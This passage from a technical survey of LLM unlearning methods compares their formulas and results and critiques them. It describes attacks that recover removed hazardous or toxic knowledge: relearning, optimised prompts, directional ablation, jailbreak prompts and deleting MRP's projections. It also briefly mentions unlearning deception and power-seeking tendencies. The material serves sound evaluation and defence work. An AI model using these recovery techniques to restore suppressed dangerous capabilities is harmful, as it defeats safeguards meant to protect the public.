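$$\mathrm{Change}_k=\frac{|(h_u-h_o)\cdot v_k|}{\sum_j|(h_u-h_o)\cdot v_j|},\qquad \mathrm{Recovery}_k=\frac{(h_u-h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u-h_o)\cdot v_k}$$

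After gradient ascent, the change ratio was highest for the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along these components and much less along the minor ones. The pattern was the same with NPO, RMU and several other methods.

The high change ratios are less informative than they look. If unlearning merely shrank every activation by a tenth, most of the movement would also lie along the directions where activations vary most. The difference in recovery is the more interesting finding, and the paper derives it from a simplified model of training. If σ_k² is the variance along component k, each relearning step reverses a share of the remaining change proportional to σ_k². After T steps,

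$$\mathrm{Recovery}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where c is a constant that depends on the training setup. Take c = 0.001 and two components with σ = 10 and σ = 1. After 30 steps, the exponent is 0.001 × 100 × 30 = 3 for the dominant component, so training has reversed 95% of the change. For the minor component the exponent is 0.03 and the recovery is 3%. It would take 3,000 steps to reach 95% there.

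Suppose unlearning moved an activation by 9 along the dominant component and by 1 along the minor one, giving change ratios of 0.9 and 0.1. After the 30 steps, the larger change has shrunk from 9 to 0.45, and the smaller one from 1 to 0.97. The minor component's share of the total change has therefore risen from a tenth to about two-thirds.

According to the formula, even minor components recover eventually. The researchers add that they may not recover in practice, because different texts push the model in different directions along a minor component, and averaging over a training batch largely cancels these pushes.

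The derivation assumes that weight changes are small enough for the network to respond linearly, and that the relearning data vary along the same dominant components as the forget set. It also assumes that RMU's random target is small compared with the main variation in the activations. This last assumption is hard to reconcile with how RMU works, which is by adding a very long vector.

The size of the original change does not appear in the formula, so a larger change of the same kind should be just as easy to reverse. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports results that fit this prediction. After relearning, Adaptive RMU, which scales up the added vector, regained 30 points of WMDP accuracy, and standard RMU regained 27. The collapsed models of Xu and colleagues don't fit it. Relearning reduced the mean PCA distance by 88% (from 11.5 to 1.4) in the gradient-ascent model that recovered,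 but by only 21% (from 133 to 105) in the one that didn't. These distances are measured along the two most dominant components, which should recover fastest. Large changes along them can evidently be permanent, though only in models that unlearning has ruined.

### Three ways to change the unlearning step

If the account is right, unlearning should last longer when it avoids the dominant components. The researchers tested this with Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which they combined with two techniques from Sondej and Yang.

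MLP Breaking is a loss that makes each MLP's output m on forget-set text perpendicular to the original output m_0:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MB}}=\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\max\left(0,\ \frac{m\cdot m_0}{\lVert m_0\rVert^2}\right)\right]$$

The loss starts at 1 and reaches 0 once the output has no component along the original. Sondej and Yang avoid cosine similarity here because training can lower it by adding a large random vector while leaving the original signal in place, which disrupts the model more.

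Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) works with any loss and changes the weight update. For a weight matrix with input x and output gradient g, the usual update is proportional to the product of the two. CIR first removes from each its average direction and its leading principal components:

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,(P_g\,g)(P_x\,x)^{\top}$$

Here η is the learning rate, and P_g and P_x stand for the removal. In the example with capitals, the input for France is (3, 1), and CIR would remove the shared first entry, leaving (0, 1). Unlearning would then lower only the weight that Spain doesn't use. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the inputs and 36 from the gradients.

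MCU instead changes the loss, removing the average direction and the leading components from m and m_0 before computing MLP Breaking. Suppose the original output is (10, 1), with the first entry along a leading component. The dot product of this output with itself is 101, and the first entry contributes 100, so MLP Breaking mainly reduces that entry. MCU removes the first entry from the calculation, so the loss falls only if the second entry shrinks.

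### What the results imply

The researchers tested the combinations on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's split. The table shows accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, measured as the average probability, in percent, that the model assigns to the correct answer.

| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
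| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Guessing would give 25%, so the original model is 32.6 points above chance. After relearning, MLP Breaking still suppressed about 6% of that margin on its own, 17% with MCU, 63% with CIR and 80% with both. The same additions helped RMU in the same order, but by less. Accuracy after relearning was 54.6% for RMU alone, 53.9% with MCU, 50.5% with CIR and 43.3% with both.

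The best evidence for the principal-component account is a control experiment on top of CIR. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when the 32 leading directions were removed from the loss, compared with 36.9% for 32 middle components and 37.6% for 32 random directions, which is about the same as removing none. The benefit therefore depends on removing the dominant directions. MCU also kept its advantage among models that had forgotten equally much, with 32.6% against 38.9%. The held-out part contains only about 40 questions, so each of these gaps amounts to two or three questions. However, MCU also lowered accuracy after relearning on the biology questions and in two other model families.

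However, MCU adds little without CIR, which suggests the account is incomplete. If recovery depended mainly on which activation directions the loss targets, MCU alone should have made a large difference. CIR made most of the difference, even though the researchers found that unlearning with CIR still moves activations mainly along dominant components.

A likely reason is that MCU does not filter the inputs to the weight update. In the example with capitals, a loss that targets only what is specific to France still produces an update proportional to the full input, (3, 1). Most of the change then falls on the weight that Spain also uses, so training on Spain can reverse it. The paper's analysis of CIR supports this explanation. It estimates that relearning reverses a weight change at a rate of about α·β, where α is the variance of the inputs along the direction that the change responds to,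 and β is the corresponding quantity for the output gradients. If both are 100 for shared directions and 1 for specific ones, an ordinary update decays at a rate of 10,000, and an update with both inputs and gradients filtered decays at a rate of 1. Filtering only one of them leaves the rate at 100, which may still be fast enough for complete recovery.

Another explanation is damage to the model. MLP Breaking raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 13% with neither CIR nor MCU, by 10.5% with MCU alone, and by 0.1% in both versions that used CIR. By Sondej and Yang's threshold, nearly all the forgetting in the two more damaged models should be reversible, with or without MCU. The two explanations are compatible, since an update through shared inputs also does more collateral damage.

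Avoiding dominant components in the loss may not be necessary either. The researchers also combined MLP Breaking and CIR with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a model so that small changes to its weights barely change the loss. With this combination, accuracy after relearning was 28.5% on the cybersecurity questions, lower than with MCU. Accuracy was lower with MCU on the other two datasets, at 26.4% against 31.4% on biology and 30.9% against 36.9% on the years of historical events.

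CIR treats whatever is common across the forget texts as irrelevant. This works for a fact such as the capital of France, because few texts depend on it. Sondej and Yang expect it to fail for behavioural tendencies such as deception or power-seeking, because representations of these tendencies may occur in many of the texts, and the filter would then remove what unlearning should target.

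## Training objectives defined on internal representations

RMU and MLP Breaking belong to a growing group of methods that compute their loss on hidden states, the activations inside the network. The argument for this is that a model can achieve a low loss on its answers while its hidden states still encode the information it should forget.

### Why a loss on answers can miss a hidden state

Reisizadeh and colleagues make this case with a theorem in two halves. One half, described earlier, limits what the output can reveal about an answer S that lies along a direction v which the output matrix nearly ignores. The other half gives a minimum for what the hidden state R contains:

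$$I(S;R)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

Here μ_S is the average position along v for each answer, and τ² is the variance of the noise around that position. N, the entropy power, equals the variance of μ_S if μ_S is normally distributed. Suppose it is, with variance 3, and the noise has variance 1. The hidden state then contains at least ½ log 4 = 0.69 nats, or one bit, of information about the answer. If a step of length 1 along v changes the token scores by at most 0.01, the output contains at most 0.01² × 3 = 0.0003 nats, less than a thousandth of a bit.

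The limit on the output depends on the output matrix, and the minimum for the hidden state depends on the backbone, all the layers below that matrix. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that the limit on the output can go to zero while the minimum for the hidden state stays as large as before. But their theorem takes the matrix and the backbone as given and does not model how training changes them. The two quantities would separate in this way if a method trained only the output matrix, but common methods train the backbone and, as noted earlier, hardly change the output matrix.

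The proof also assumes that the noise is independent of both the text and the answer. An ordinary transformer computes its hidden state from the text without randomness, so this assumption can't hold exactly. If the number of possible answers is finite, N is zero, and the lower bound guarantees only that the information isn't negative.

The gradient gives a simpler reason for concern. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the entries of g sum to zero for any loss on the probabilities. With W as the output matrix, the pull on the final hidden state h along v is

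$$v\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h}=(Wv)\cdot g$$

If v adds the same amount to every score, this product is zero, so training on outputs does not directly change the information along v, though it may still do so indirectly through shared weights. A vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions, so a direction with no effect on the output probabilities is unlikely, but training has only a weak direct effect along any direction that barely changes them.

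### Making probes fail

Reisizadeh and colleagues' remedy is probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS), which adds a penalty to NPO with a retain term. At several layers, a probe learns to write the forget-set text from the hidden states, and the model learns to make the best such probe fail:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{R}-\frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{\ell\in P}\min_{\phi_\ell}\mathcal{L}^{\ell}_{\mathrm{probe}}(\theta,\phi_\ell)$$

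P is the set of probed layers, and φ_ℓ denotes the weights of the probe at layer ℓ. On TOFU, the probed layers were 8, 10, 12 and 14 of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles, they were layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of Llama-2-7B. The probes add about two hours to training and increase memory use by 15% to 50%.

The table gives word-overlap scores on MUSE-News. Relearning consisted of 75 training steps on examples from the forget set.

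| Method | Reciting articles, unlearned | Reciting articles, relearned | Answering questions, unlearned | Answering questions, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS did not change how well the model forgot at first, but the forgetting lasted longer. After relearning, PARS's scores were 35% and 10% lower than those of NPO with SAM. The paper's text lists these gaps as 61% and 19%, which don't match its results.

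The evidence on TOFU is weaker. After unlearning, 13.0% of the PARS model's answers implied the true one, compared with 18.6% for NPO and 26.7% for the original model, although the paper calls the PARS result perfect forgetting. Relearning raised both unlearned models to 20.4%, so the PARS model regained more. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question, the chance that at least one was right was 73.7% for PARS, 75.9% for NPO and 84.3% for the original.

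One result suggests that the penalty changes the model too much. A membership inference score that is high for memorised text was −1.8 for the original model, between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other unlearning methods, and −104.6 for PARS. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better. But a model never trained on text about these authors would probably assign the text only a somewhat low probability, so such an extreme score could reveal what the model had unlearned. The probe term may be the cause because, like gradient ascent, it rewards an ever larger loss.

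### Making forget text look like acceptable text

REPO, the method of Sepahvand and colleagues, needs pairs of texts. Each of 24,576 prompts comes with a harmless continuation and a toxic one, which a text generator wrote under the guidance of a toxicity classifier. A small network, the discriminator, reads the hidden state of each token after the last transformer block and outputs q, the probability that the token comes from a toxic text. With d = 1 for toxic texts, d = 0 for harmless ones and n tokens in a text, its loss is

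$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{disc}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{t}\big(d\log q_t+(1-d)\log(1-q_t)\big)\Big]$$

The discriminator tries to lower this loss while the language model tries to raise it. If the two kinds of token become indistinguishable, the discriminator can do no better than q = 0.5, where the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. A second term holds the model's predictions on harmless text close to those of a frozen copy of the original:

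$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}-(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{disc}}$$

The method works better when the discriminator judges single tokens rather than short segments. When Sepahvand and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each segment before passing them to the discriminator, the changes spread to neighbouring harmless words, and the balance between detoxification and general ability got worse.

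REPO resisted optimised prompts best. Sepahvand and colleagues searched for text that would make the unlearned model's hidden states resemble the original model's. In GPT-2 Medium, this attack raised toxicity from 0.206 to 0.208 for REPO, from 0.230 to 0.347 for NPO, and from 0.224 to 0.660 for DPO.

Other tests were less favourable to REPO. Directional ablation, with one direction per block, raised the REPO model's toxicity to 0.308, about the same as DPO's 0.315. The original model scored 0.513, so removing these directions undid a third of REPO's effect. In Gemma-2B the same test had almost no effect. On prompts like those used for unlearning, relearning from ten toxic examples raised the GPT-2 model's toxicity by 0.053 with REPO, 0.056 with DPO and 0.059 with NPO. REPO's toxicity remained lower than the others' because it had started lower.

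REPO changes the weights more than DPO and NPO do, but it leaves the most toxic neurons nearly intact. Their key and value vectors kept a cosine similarity close to 1 with the originals, and the neurons changed mainly in how strongly they fired. Lee and colleagues found the same after DPO, so an objective on hidden states can also weaken neurons' activations without erasing what the neurons store.

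### Making a person look unknown

Texts about real people have no obvious harmless counterparts to pair them with, so *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Ito and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's response to names that weren't in its training data. The method builds on a finding by Ferrando and colleagues (2024) that some sparse-autoencoder features fire on names familiar to a model and others on unfamiliar names. To find these features, the paper compares how often each one fires on names from Wikipedia and on invented names from TOFU. A feature counts as "known" if its rate is more than 40 percentage points higher on the Wikipedia names, and as "unknown" if it is more than 40 points lower.

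Training lowers the known features K and raises the unknown features U on the last token of the target's name:

$$\mathcal{L}_\ell=\sum_{j\in K}\max(0,\,z_j+c)+\sum_{j\in U}\max(0,\,c-z_j)$$

Here z_j is the value of feature j before its activation function, and c is 1. A known feature with a value of 2 adds 3 to the loss, and adds nothing once its value falls to −1. The loss therefore has a lower bound, unlike the loss used in gradient ascent. Optimising all layers together was unstable, so Yamashita and colleagues pick one layer at random for each round of training.

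They tested the method on 100 famous people from the RWKU benchmark and stopped each run before accuracy on other people fell by more than 10%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method lowered accuracy on questions about the forgotten people from 81.1% to 46.8%. The best alternative, RMU applied to the last token of the name, lowered it to 56.9%, and the best version of gradient ascent to 65.5%. In Gemma-2-9B, the method lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 57.1%. Much of the knowledge remained, and jailbreak prompts recovered more of it. The Llama model answered 37.9% of ordinary questions correctly, but 56.3% of questions with jailbreak prompts.

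Yamashita and colleagues also examined the features for 20 people after longer unlearning, which continued until the model answered none of the questions or reached 200 rounds. Gradient ascent lowered the known features somewhat but did not raise the unknown ones, so although these models no longer stated the facts, their features still responded differently to the person's name than to a stranger's. The new method shifted both kinds of feature, as its loss requires.

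As a separate check, they projected the hidden state at the person's name onto the vocabulary and measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in passages about that person. Gradient ascent left this share almost unchanged, while their method reduced it substantially in the middle and later layers. But the models in this check had trained for longer than the ones that scored well on retained knowledge.

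The features may control whether the model looks up facts about a person, in which case changing them to make a name look unknown would leave the facts in place. The method's stated goal also requires no change on text that doesn't contain the name, so a model that has "forgotten" Stephen King by this standard could still name him when someone asks who wrote *The Shining*.

### Compressing what the representation contains

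Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, set a target that doesn't depend on any particular feature. The representation should carry no information about which forget-set example produced it. They work with image classifiers, leave the network as it is, and add a small map f after the penultimate layer. With z for an original representation, z_R for one from the retain set and z_F for one from the forget set, the loss is

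$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert z_R-f(z_R)\rVert^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert z-f(z_F)\rVert^2$$

where z in the second term comes from the whole dataset and β is 0.001. The first term keeps retained images where they were. The second is smallest when every forgotten image lands on the average representation, where nothing distinguishes one from another. Almudévar and Ortega derive the second term as an upper limit on the information that remains, but the limit is loose. Even when all forgotten images share one point and the information is zero, the term still equals β times half the variance of all representations.

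Removing ten classes from a Tiny ImageNet classifier left 0.6% accuracy on those classes and 58.7% on the others, close to the retrained model's 0.0% and 59.7%. The method was 233 times as fast as retraining. A version that needs no retain data was 757 times as fast, but kept only 51.6% accuracy on the other classes.

The method did worse at forgetting a random tenth of the images. For this task, a membership inference test can check the result independently, and a good score is close to the retrained model's.

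| Dataset | Original (%) | Unlearned (%) | Retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.0 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 70.9 | 68.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 79.2 | 75.6 | 73.0 |

Unlearning moved the score clearly towards that of the retrained model only on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the score moved slightly away from it.

Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that the unchanged network still encodes the forget set and that their method protects a model only if users can see nothing but its outputs. The main version of f and the classifier's last layer are both linear, so their matrices can be multiplied into a single new last layer. This version therefore amounts to an edit of the readout, although its loss is defined on representations. Almudévar and Ortega suggest that future work train the whole network with the same losses and extend the approach to language models.

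### Projecting out a subspace

A projection is stronger than a penalty because it deletes part of the hidden state on every input. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, wanted forgetting that survives later unlearning requests. When they used gradient ascent to make LLaMA2-7B forget school biology, its accuracy on the subject fell from 64.0% to 36.3%. Unlearning chemistry next raised biology accuracy to 41.1%, and unlearning physics raised it to 44.7%. In most layers, the gradients for the new subject partly opposed those for biology, so each new request undid some of the earlier forgetting.

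Metamorphosis Representation Projection (MRP) multiplies the hidden state after two chosen layers by

$$P=I-Q^{\top}Q$$

where the rows of Q have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The product removes everything along those rows. If Q has the single row (0, 1), both (3, 2) and (3, −7) become (3, 0), and no later layer can tell them apart.

To initialize Q, Wu and colleagues collect hidden states on 200 retain examples and remove the subspace these span from the hidden states on forget examples. The two leading principal components of what remains become rows of Q. They then train Q with gradient difference, an ordinary loss on outputs, so only the starting point and the form of MRP's edit come from the representation. Starting from random rows worked much worse.

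The model was made to forget four science subjects while keeping its knowledge of language and social science. In the table, a score of 1 means accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing on the forgotten subjects and is unchanged on the others.

| Method | After one subject | After four in sequence | All four at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.585 | 0.387 | 0.675 |
| NPO | 0.982 | 0.172 | 0.943 |
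| RMU | 0.777 | 0.104 | 0.767 |
| O3 | 0.889 | 0.785 | 0.878 |
| MRP | 0.950 | 0.905 | 0.988 |

O3 trains separate add-on weights for each unlearning request and a detector that recognises forbidden inputs. MRP has a large advantage only when requests arrive in sequence. With three or four rows per subject, its score after unlearning one subject was 1.11 or 1.22. A score above 1 means the model did worse than guessing on the forgotten subject or better than before on the others, and missing knowledge would not explain either result.

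Wu and colleagues also trained the model to forget questions about how genes produce traits, then fine-tuned it on questions about heredity and biological classification. After five passes of fine-tuning, accuracy on the forgotten questions was 38.3% with MRP and at least 50.6% with the other methods. Guessing gives about 35%.

They attribute this to the projection being irreversible, but it is irreversible only if the rows of Q have length exactly 1. Training changes their length, and the published algorithm rescales them only when the next request arrives. If a row shrinks to 0.95, about 10% of the signal along it survives, and a later layer could amplify it. The two directions probably carry a signal that the model needs in order to use what it knows about a school subject, since two directions can't contain the subject itself.

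### Choosing the layer for each input

All of these methods apply their losses or edits at layers that don't depend on the input. TULIP, the method of Kim and colleagues, chooses a layer for each token of each forget-set answer, because models settle on different tokens at different depths. It uses the logit lens to find the earliest layer ℓ from which the correct token t stays on top, then makes the hidden state there perpendicular to that token's output vector e_t:

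$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_F\left[\cos^2\big(N(h_\ell),\,e_t\big)\right]$$

N is the model's final rescaling. Later layers receive no gradient from that token. A retain term keeps the hidden states on other data close to the original model's at every layer, because a layer that forms one answer may read out a different one.

On Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP passed TOFU's test against the retrained reference for 2, 10 and 20 forgotten authors, with average p-values of 0.97, 0.89 and 0.72. The best alternatives reached 0.84, 0.54 and 0.16. When prompted for the name of a geology author born in Karachi, the TULIP model and the retrained reference both gave the same wrong name, "Anaya Jehangir", while most of the other unlearned models still gave the true name or a garbled version of it. However, with 20 authors and a 3-billion-parameter model, LUNAR scored higher than TULIP (0.37 versus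 0.16).

On WMDP, TULIP lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 42.7% to 26.7% in cybersecurity and from 64.7% to 37.0% in biology. Both are the lowest scores in the comparison, but the baselines were weak. RMU lowered biology accuracy only to 45.2% in these experiments, compared with 31.2% in Li and colleagues' own tests. Unlearning biology with TULIP also lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by six points.

The loss probably suppresses some tokens too strongly. As described earlier, the retrained reference can already predict many of the tokens in these answers, so a faithful method would leave those predictions unchanged. TULIP's loss suppresses all of them, and only the retain term counteracts this.

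### Testing the objectives with other measures

None of these methods needs a retrained reference for training. The table lists what each method uses instead, one of its side effects, and the tests that its loss did not target.

| Method | What stands in for a reference | Effect on retained abilities | Tests outside the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARS | Nothing; the probes only set what to avoid | Other news questions: 55.2 → 41.7 | Relearning, optimised prompts, repeated sampling, membership inference |
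| REPO | Harmless continuations | MMLU in Gemma-2B: 41.8% → 42.2% | Relearning, optimised prompts, directional ablation |
| Recognition features | Names the model doesn't know | Questions about other people (Llama): 83.9% → 83.5% | Jailbreaks, vocabulary projection |
| Representation Unlearning | The average representation | Other Tiny ImageNet classes: 59.7% → 58.7% | Membership inference |
| MRP | Nothing; Q avoids the retain subspace | Social science: down less than 5 points | Relearning on related topics |
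| TULIP | A right angle to the answer | MMLU after biology: 58.9% → 52.8% | Rephrased questions, compressed weights |

These outside tests matter because a model can satisfy one internal measure and still keep the knowledge in a form that the measure doesn't detect. For example, Sepahvand and colleagues swapped REPO's two-layer discriminator, which has 16 hidden units, for a linear one on GPT-2 Small. Training against the linear version lowered toxicity from 0.512 to 0.240, compared with 0.191 for the two-layer version. The linear discriminator evidently missed something that still helped the model produce toxic text, and a discriminator larger than the two-layer one might detect more.

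Kim and colleagues found a similar gap when they applied TULIP's loss a few layers before the layer that the logit lens had selected. Forgetting got worse, which they attribute to later layers still being able to recover the answer. A hidden state perpendicular to the answer's output vector can therefore still contain what the model needs to produce the answer. TULIP's forgetting survived rephrased questions (p = 0.81 for ten authors) and compression of the weights to 8 bits (p = 0.92). With 4-bit weights the p-value fell to 0.30, which is still a pass, but the drop suggests that the edit is delicate.

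Success on the measure used in training is weak evidence of unlearning. When Reisizadeh and colleagues asked the PARS model their question about the year of a party, the probe at layer 28 no longer recovered the year and produced "2 Silicon Valley techies" instead. PARS trained against four layers, including layer 28, so this result mainly shows that the training worked.

Relearning is a more independent test, and the results for PARS on news articles and for MRP are the most encouraging. But the relearning tests for PARS and REPO used examples from the forget set itself, which can teach the answers again, and neither comparison included a model that had never been trained on those examples. MRP's test used data from neighbouring topics, so its result is harder to explain as re-teaching. However, MRP trains only the projections and leaves the original weights unchanged. Anyone with the weights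 can recover the original model by deleting the projections, so a model can resist relearning while still storing everything it was meant to forget.

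## Edits confined to components found by interpretability

A loss on hidden states sets a target for the model's activations, but any of the available weights can change during training to meet it. Some researchers instead use interpretability to find the components that hold a piece of knowledge, then train or edit only those. Forget-retain pruning also selects weights before editing them, but it selects them by their size and the size of their inputs rather than by what the weights do.

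The effect of an edit depends heavily on which stage of recall the chosen components belong to. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", recall is usually thought to have two stages. In the first, fact lookup, early MLP layers recognise the name and add facts about him, including his sport, to the residual stream at the name's position. In the second, attribute extraction, later attention heads carry the sport to the last position, and late MLPs help turn it into the word "basketball".

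Editing either the lookup stage or the heads that read its output can stop the model from completing the prompt, but an edit to lookup should last longer. Suppose lookup writes a basketball signal of strength 5, and two groups of heads read it, one to complete sentences and one to answer multiple-choice questions. If unlearning disables only the first group, the second still receives the full signal, and fine-tuning only needs to repair the disabled heads. If unlearning instead lowers the signal to 0.2, both groups receive only a weak signal.

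### An early result against localisation

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps to edit it. They located facts with causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, so that the model loses the answer, then copies in activations from a clean run at a few neighbouring layers. The effect at layer ℓ is the share of the lost probability that returns:

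$$\mathrm{effect}_\ell=\frac{p_{\mathrm{restored},\ell}-p_{\mathrm{noised}}}{p_{\mathrm{clean}}-p_{\mathrm{noised}}}$$

For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring the activations around one layer raised it to 0.46, the effect at that layer would be about 0.5.

The researchers then edited 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already produced correctly. They used ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing one MLP matrix. One edit, for example, changed the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid to Sweden. Contrary to expectation, edits generally worked no better at the layers where tracing located the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained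 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing also predicted little about edit success with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact by making the true answer less likely. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that tracing shows where information passes as the model runs, and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

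The measures of success were all based on the model's output, so an edit that blocks a fact scores as well as one that removes it. The result therefore doesn't show whether an edit's location affects how long it lasts.

### Training only the lookup layers

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that it does, provided researchers look for the lookup stage. They studied Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup layers, they trained a probe at every layer to predict an athlete's sport. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so the team chose the MLPs in those layers.

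Probes need a small set of possible answers, and the facts in CounterFact are too varied for that. The researchers instead measured which components affect the gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one. They first found the heads and MLPs that affect this gap directly, and treated these as the extraction stage. They then counted the MLPs that affect the gap through the extraction stage as lookup.

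The experiments compared fine-tuning the lookup MLPs with fine-tuning components chosen by causal tracing, by a faster approximation called attribution patching, or at random. They also included training all MLPs and training the whole model. The table shows the results, in percent, of making a model forget which athletes play basketball.

| Components trained | Basketball players, completion | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
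|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Attribution patching appears to work as well as lookup when the only test is sentence completion. But the model trained with attribution patching still answered most of the questions correctly in multiple-choice form. The two-stage account predicts this result, which testing only the original prompt would have missed.

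The advantage over training the whole model is much smaller, with the right answer chosen 11.0% of the time rather than 19.6%. Both rates are below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so both models avoided the right answer. Every forgotten answer was "basketball", so the models may partly have learned to avoid that option.

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, then fine-tuned them on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. However, they write in the appendix that training the whole model, all MLPs or random components was "competitive" with lookup on this test. On CounterFact, no more than 7% returned with any method, so the relearning test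 could not distinguish between them. The evidence that causal tracing picks places where edits are easily undone is therefore stronger than the evidence that lookup edits last longer than those made by unrestricted training.

Probing gave similar results. After edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching, probes could still decode the true sport from some early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Probe accuracy was lowest after lookup edits, although training the whole model lowered it about as much in Gemma-2-9B.

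The explanation for the fragile edits has mixed support. Guo and colleagues edited CounterFact facts by training masks that delete about 6 million weights. When the mask could delete weights anywhere, it removed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads and 0.10% of those in the lookup MLPs. When causal tracing chose the components to edit, the mask removed 0.11% of the weights in the extraction heads, 0.15% in the extraction MLPs and 0.13% in the lookup MLPs, which shows little preference for extraction.

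These results are consistent with Hase and colleagues' findings that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit and that very different edits can change the original answer equally well. The new finding is that such edits can differ widely in how well they work when the question is asked in a different form.

### Removing a concept from the value vectors

A lookup layer still contains thousands of neurons, and some of them serve several topics. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces PISCES, a method that edits parts of individual value vectors. PISCES uses sparse autoencoders that other researchers trained on the MLP outputs of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so the same autoencoder can also split a single value vector into features.

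PISCES projects every feature onto the vocabulary and selects those whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens mostly belong to the target concept. The researchers check the selection by hand. The autoencoder then measures how strongly each value vector i contains each selected feature f. Call this strength m, and call the largest value for that feature in any vector m̂. PISCES edits only vectors above a threshold:

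$$m_f^i\ \ge\ \tau\,\hat m_f\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m_f^i\ \leftarrow\ -\mu\,\hat m_f$$

The constant τ sets how many vectors change, and μ sets how strongly they change. The autoencoder turns the edited features back into a vector, which replaces the original in the model. Each replacement adds a small reconstruction error, so PISCES leaves most vectors unchanged.

Suppose a value vector contains a Harry Potter feature with strength 0.8 and a railway feature with strength 0.6, and the largest Harry Potter strength anywhere is 1. With τ and μ both at 0.5, the edit changes the Harry Potter strength to −0.5 and leaves the railway strength at 0.6. Needle would have swamped both with random noise. But the edit does more than delete the Harry Potter feature, because the neuron now suppresses Harry Potter words whenever it fires. A model never trained on the books would be unlikely to contain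 such a neuron.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts and asked open questions about each one and about similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. To test relearning, they fine-tuned the models on text about the concept after filtering out any text that contained the answers. The figures are percentages of the original model's score, with Gemma before the slash and Llama after. AlphaEdit is another method for editing individual facts.

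| Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Erased concept, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 52.1 / 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 / 73.6 | 40.1 / 77.2 | 57.0 / 80.7 | 79.5 / 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
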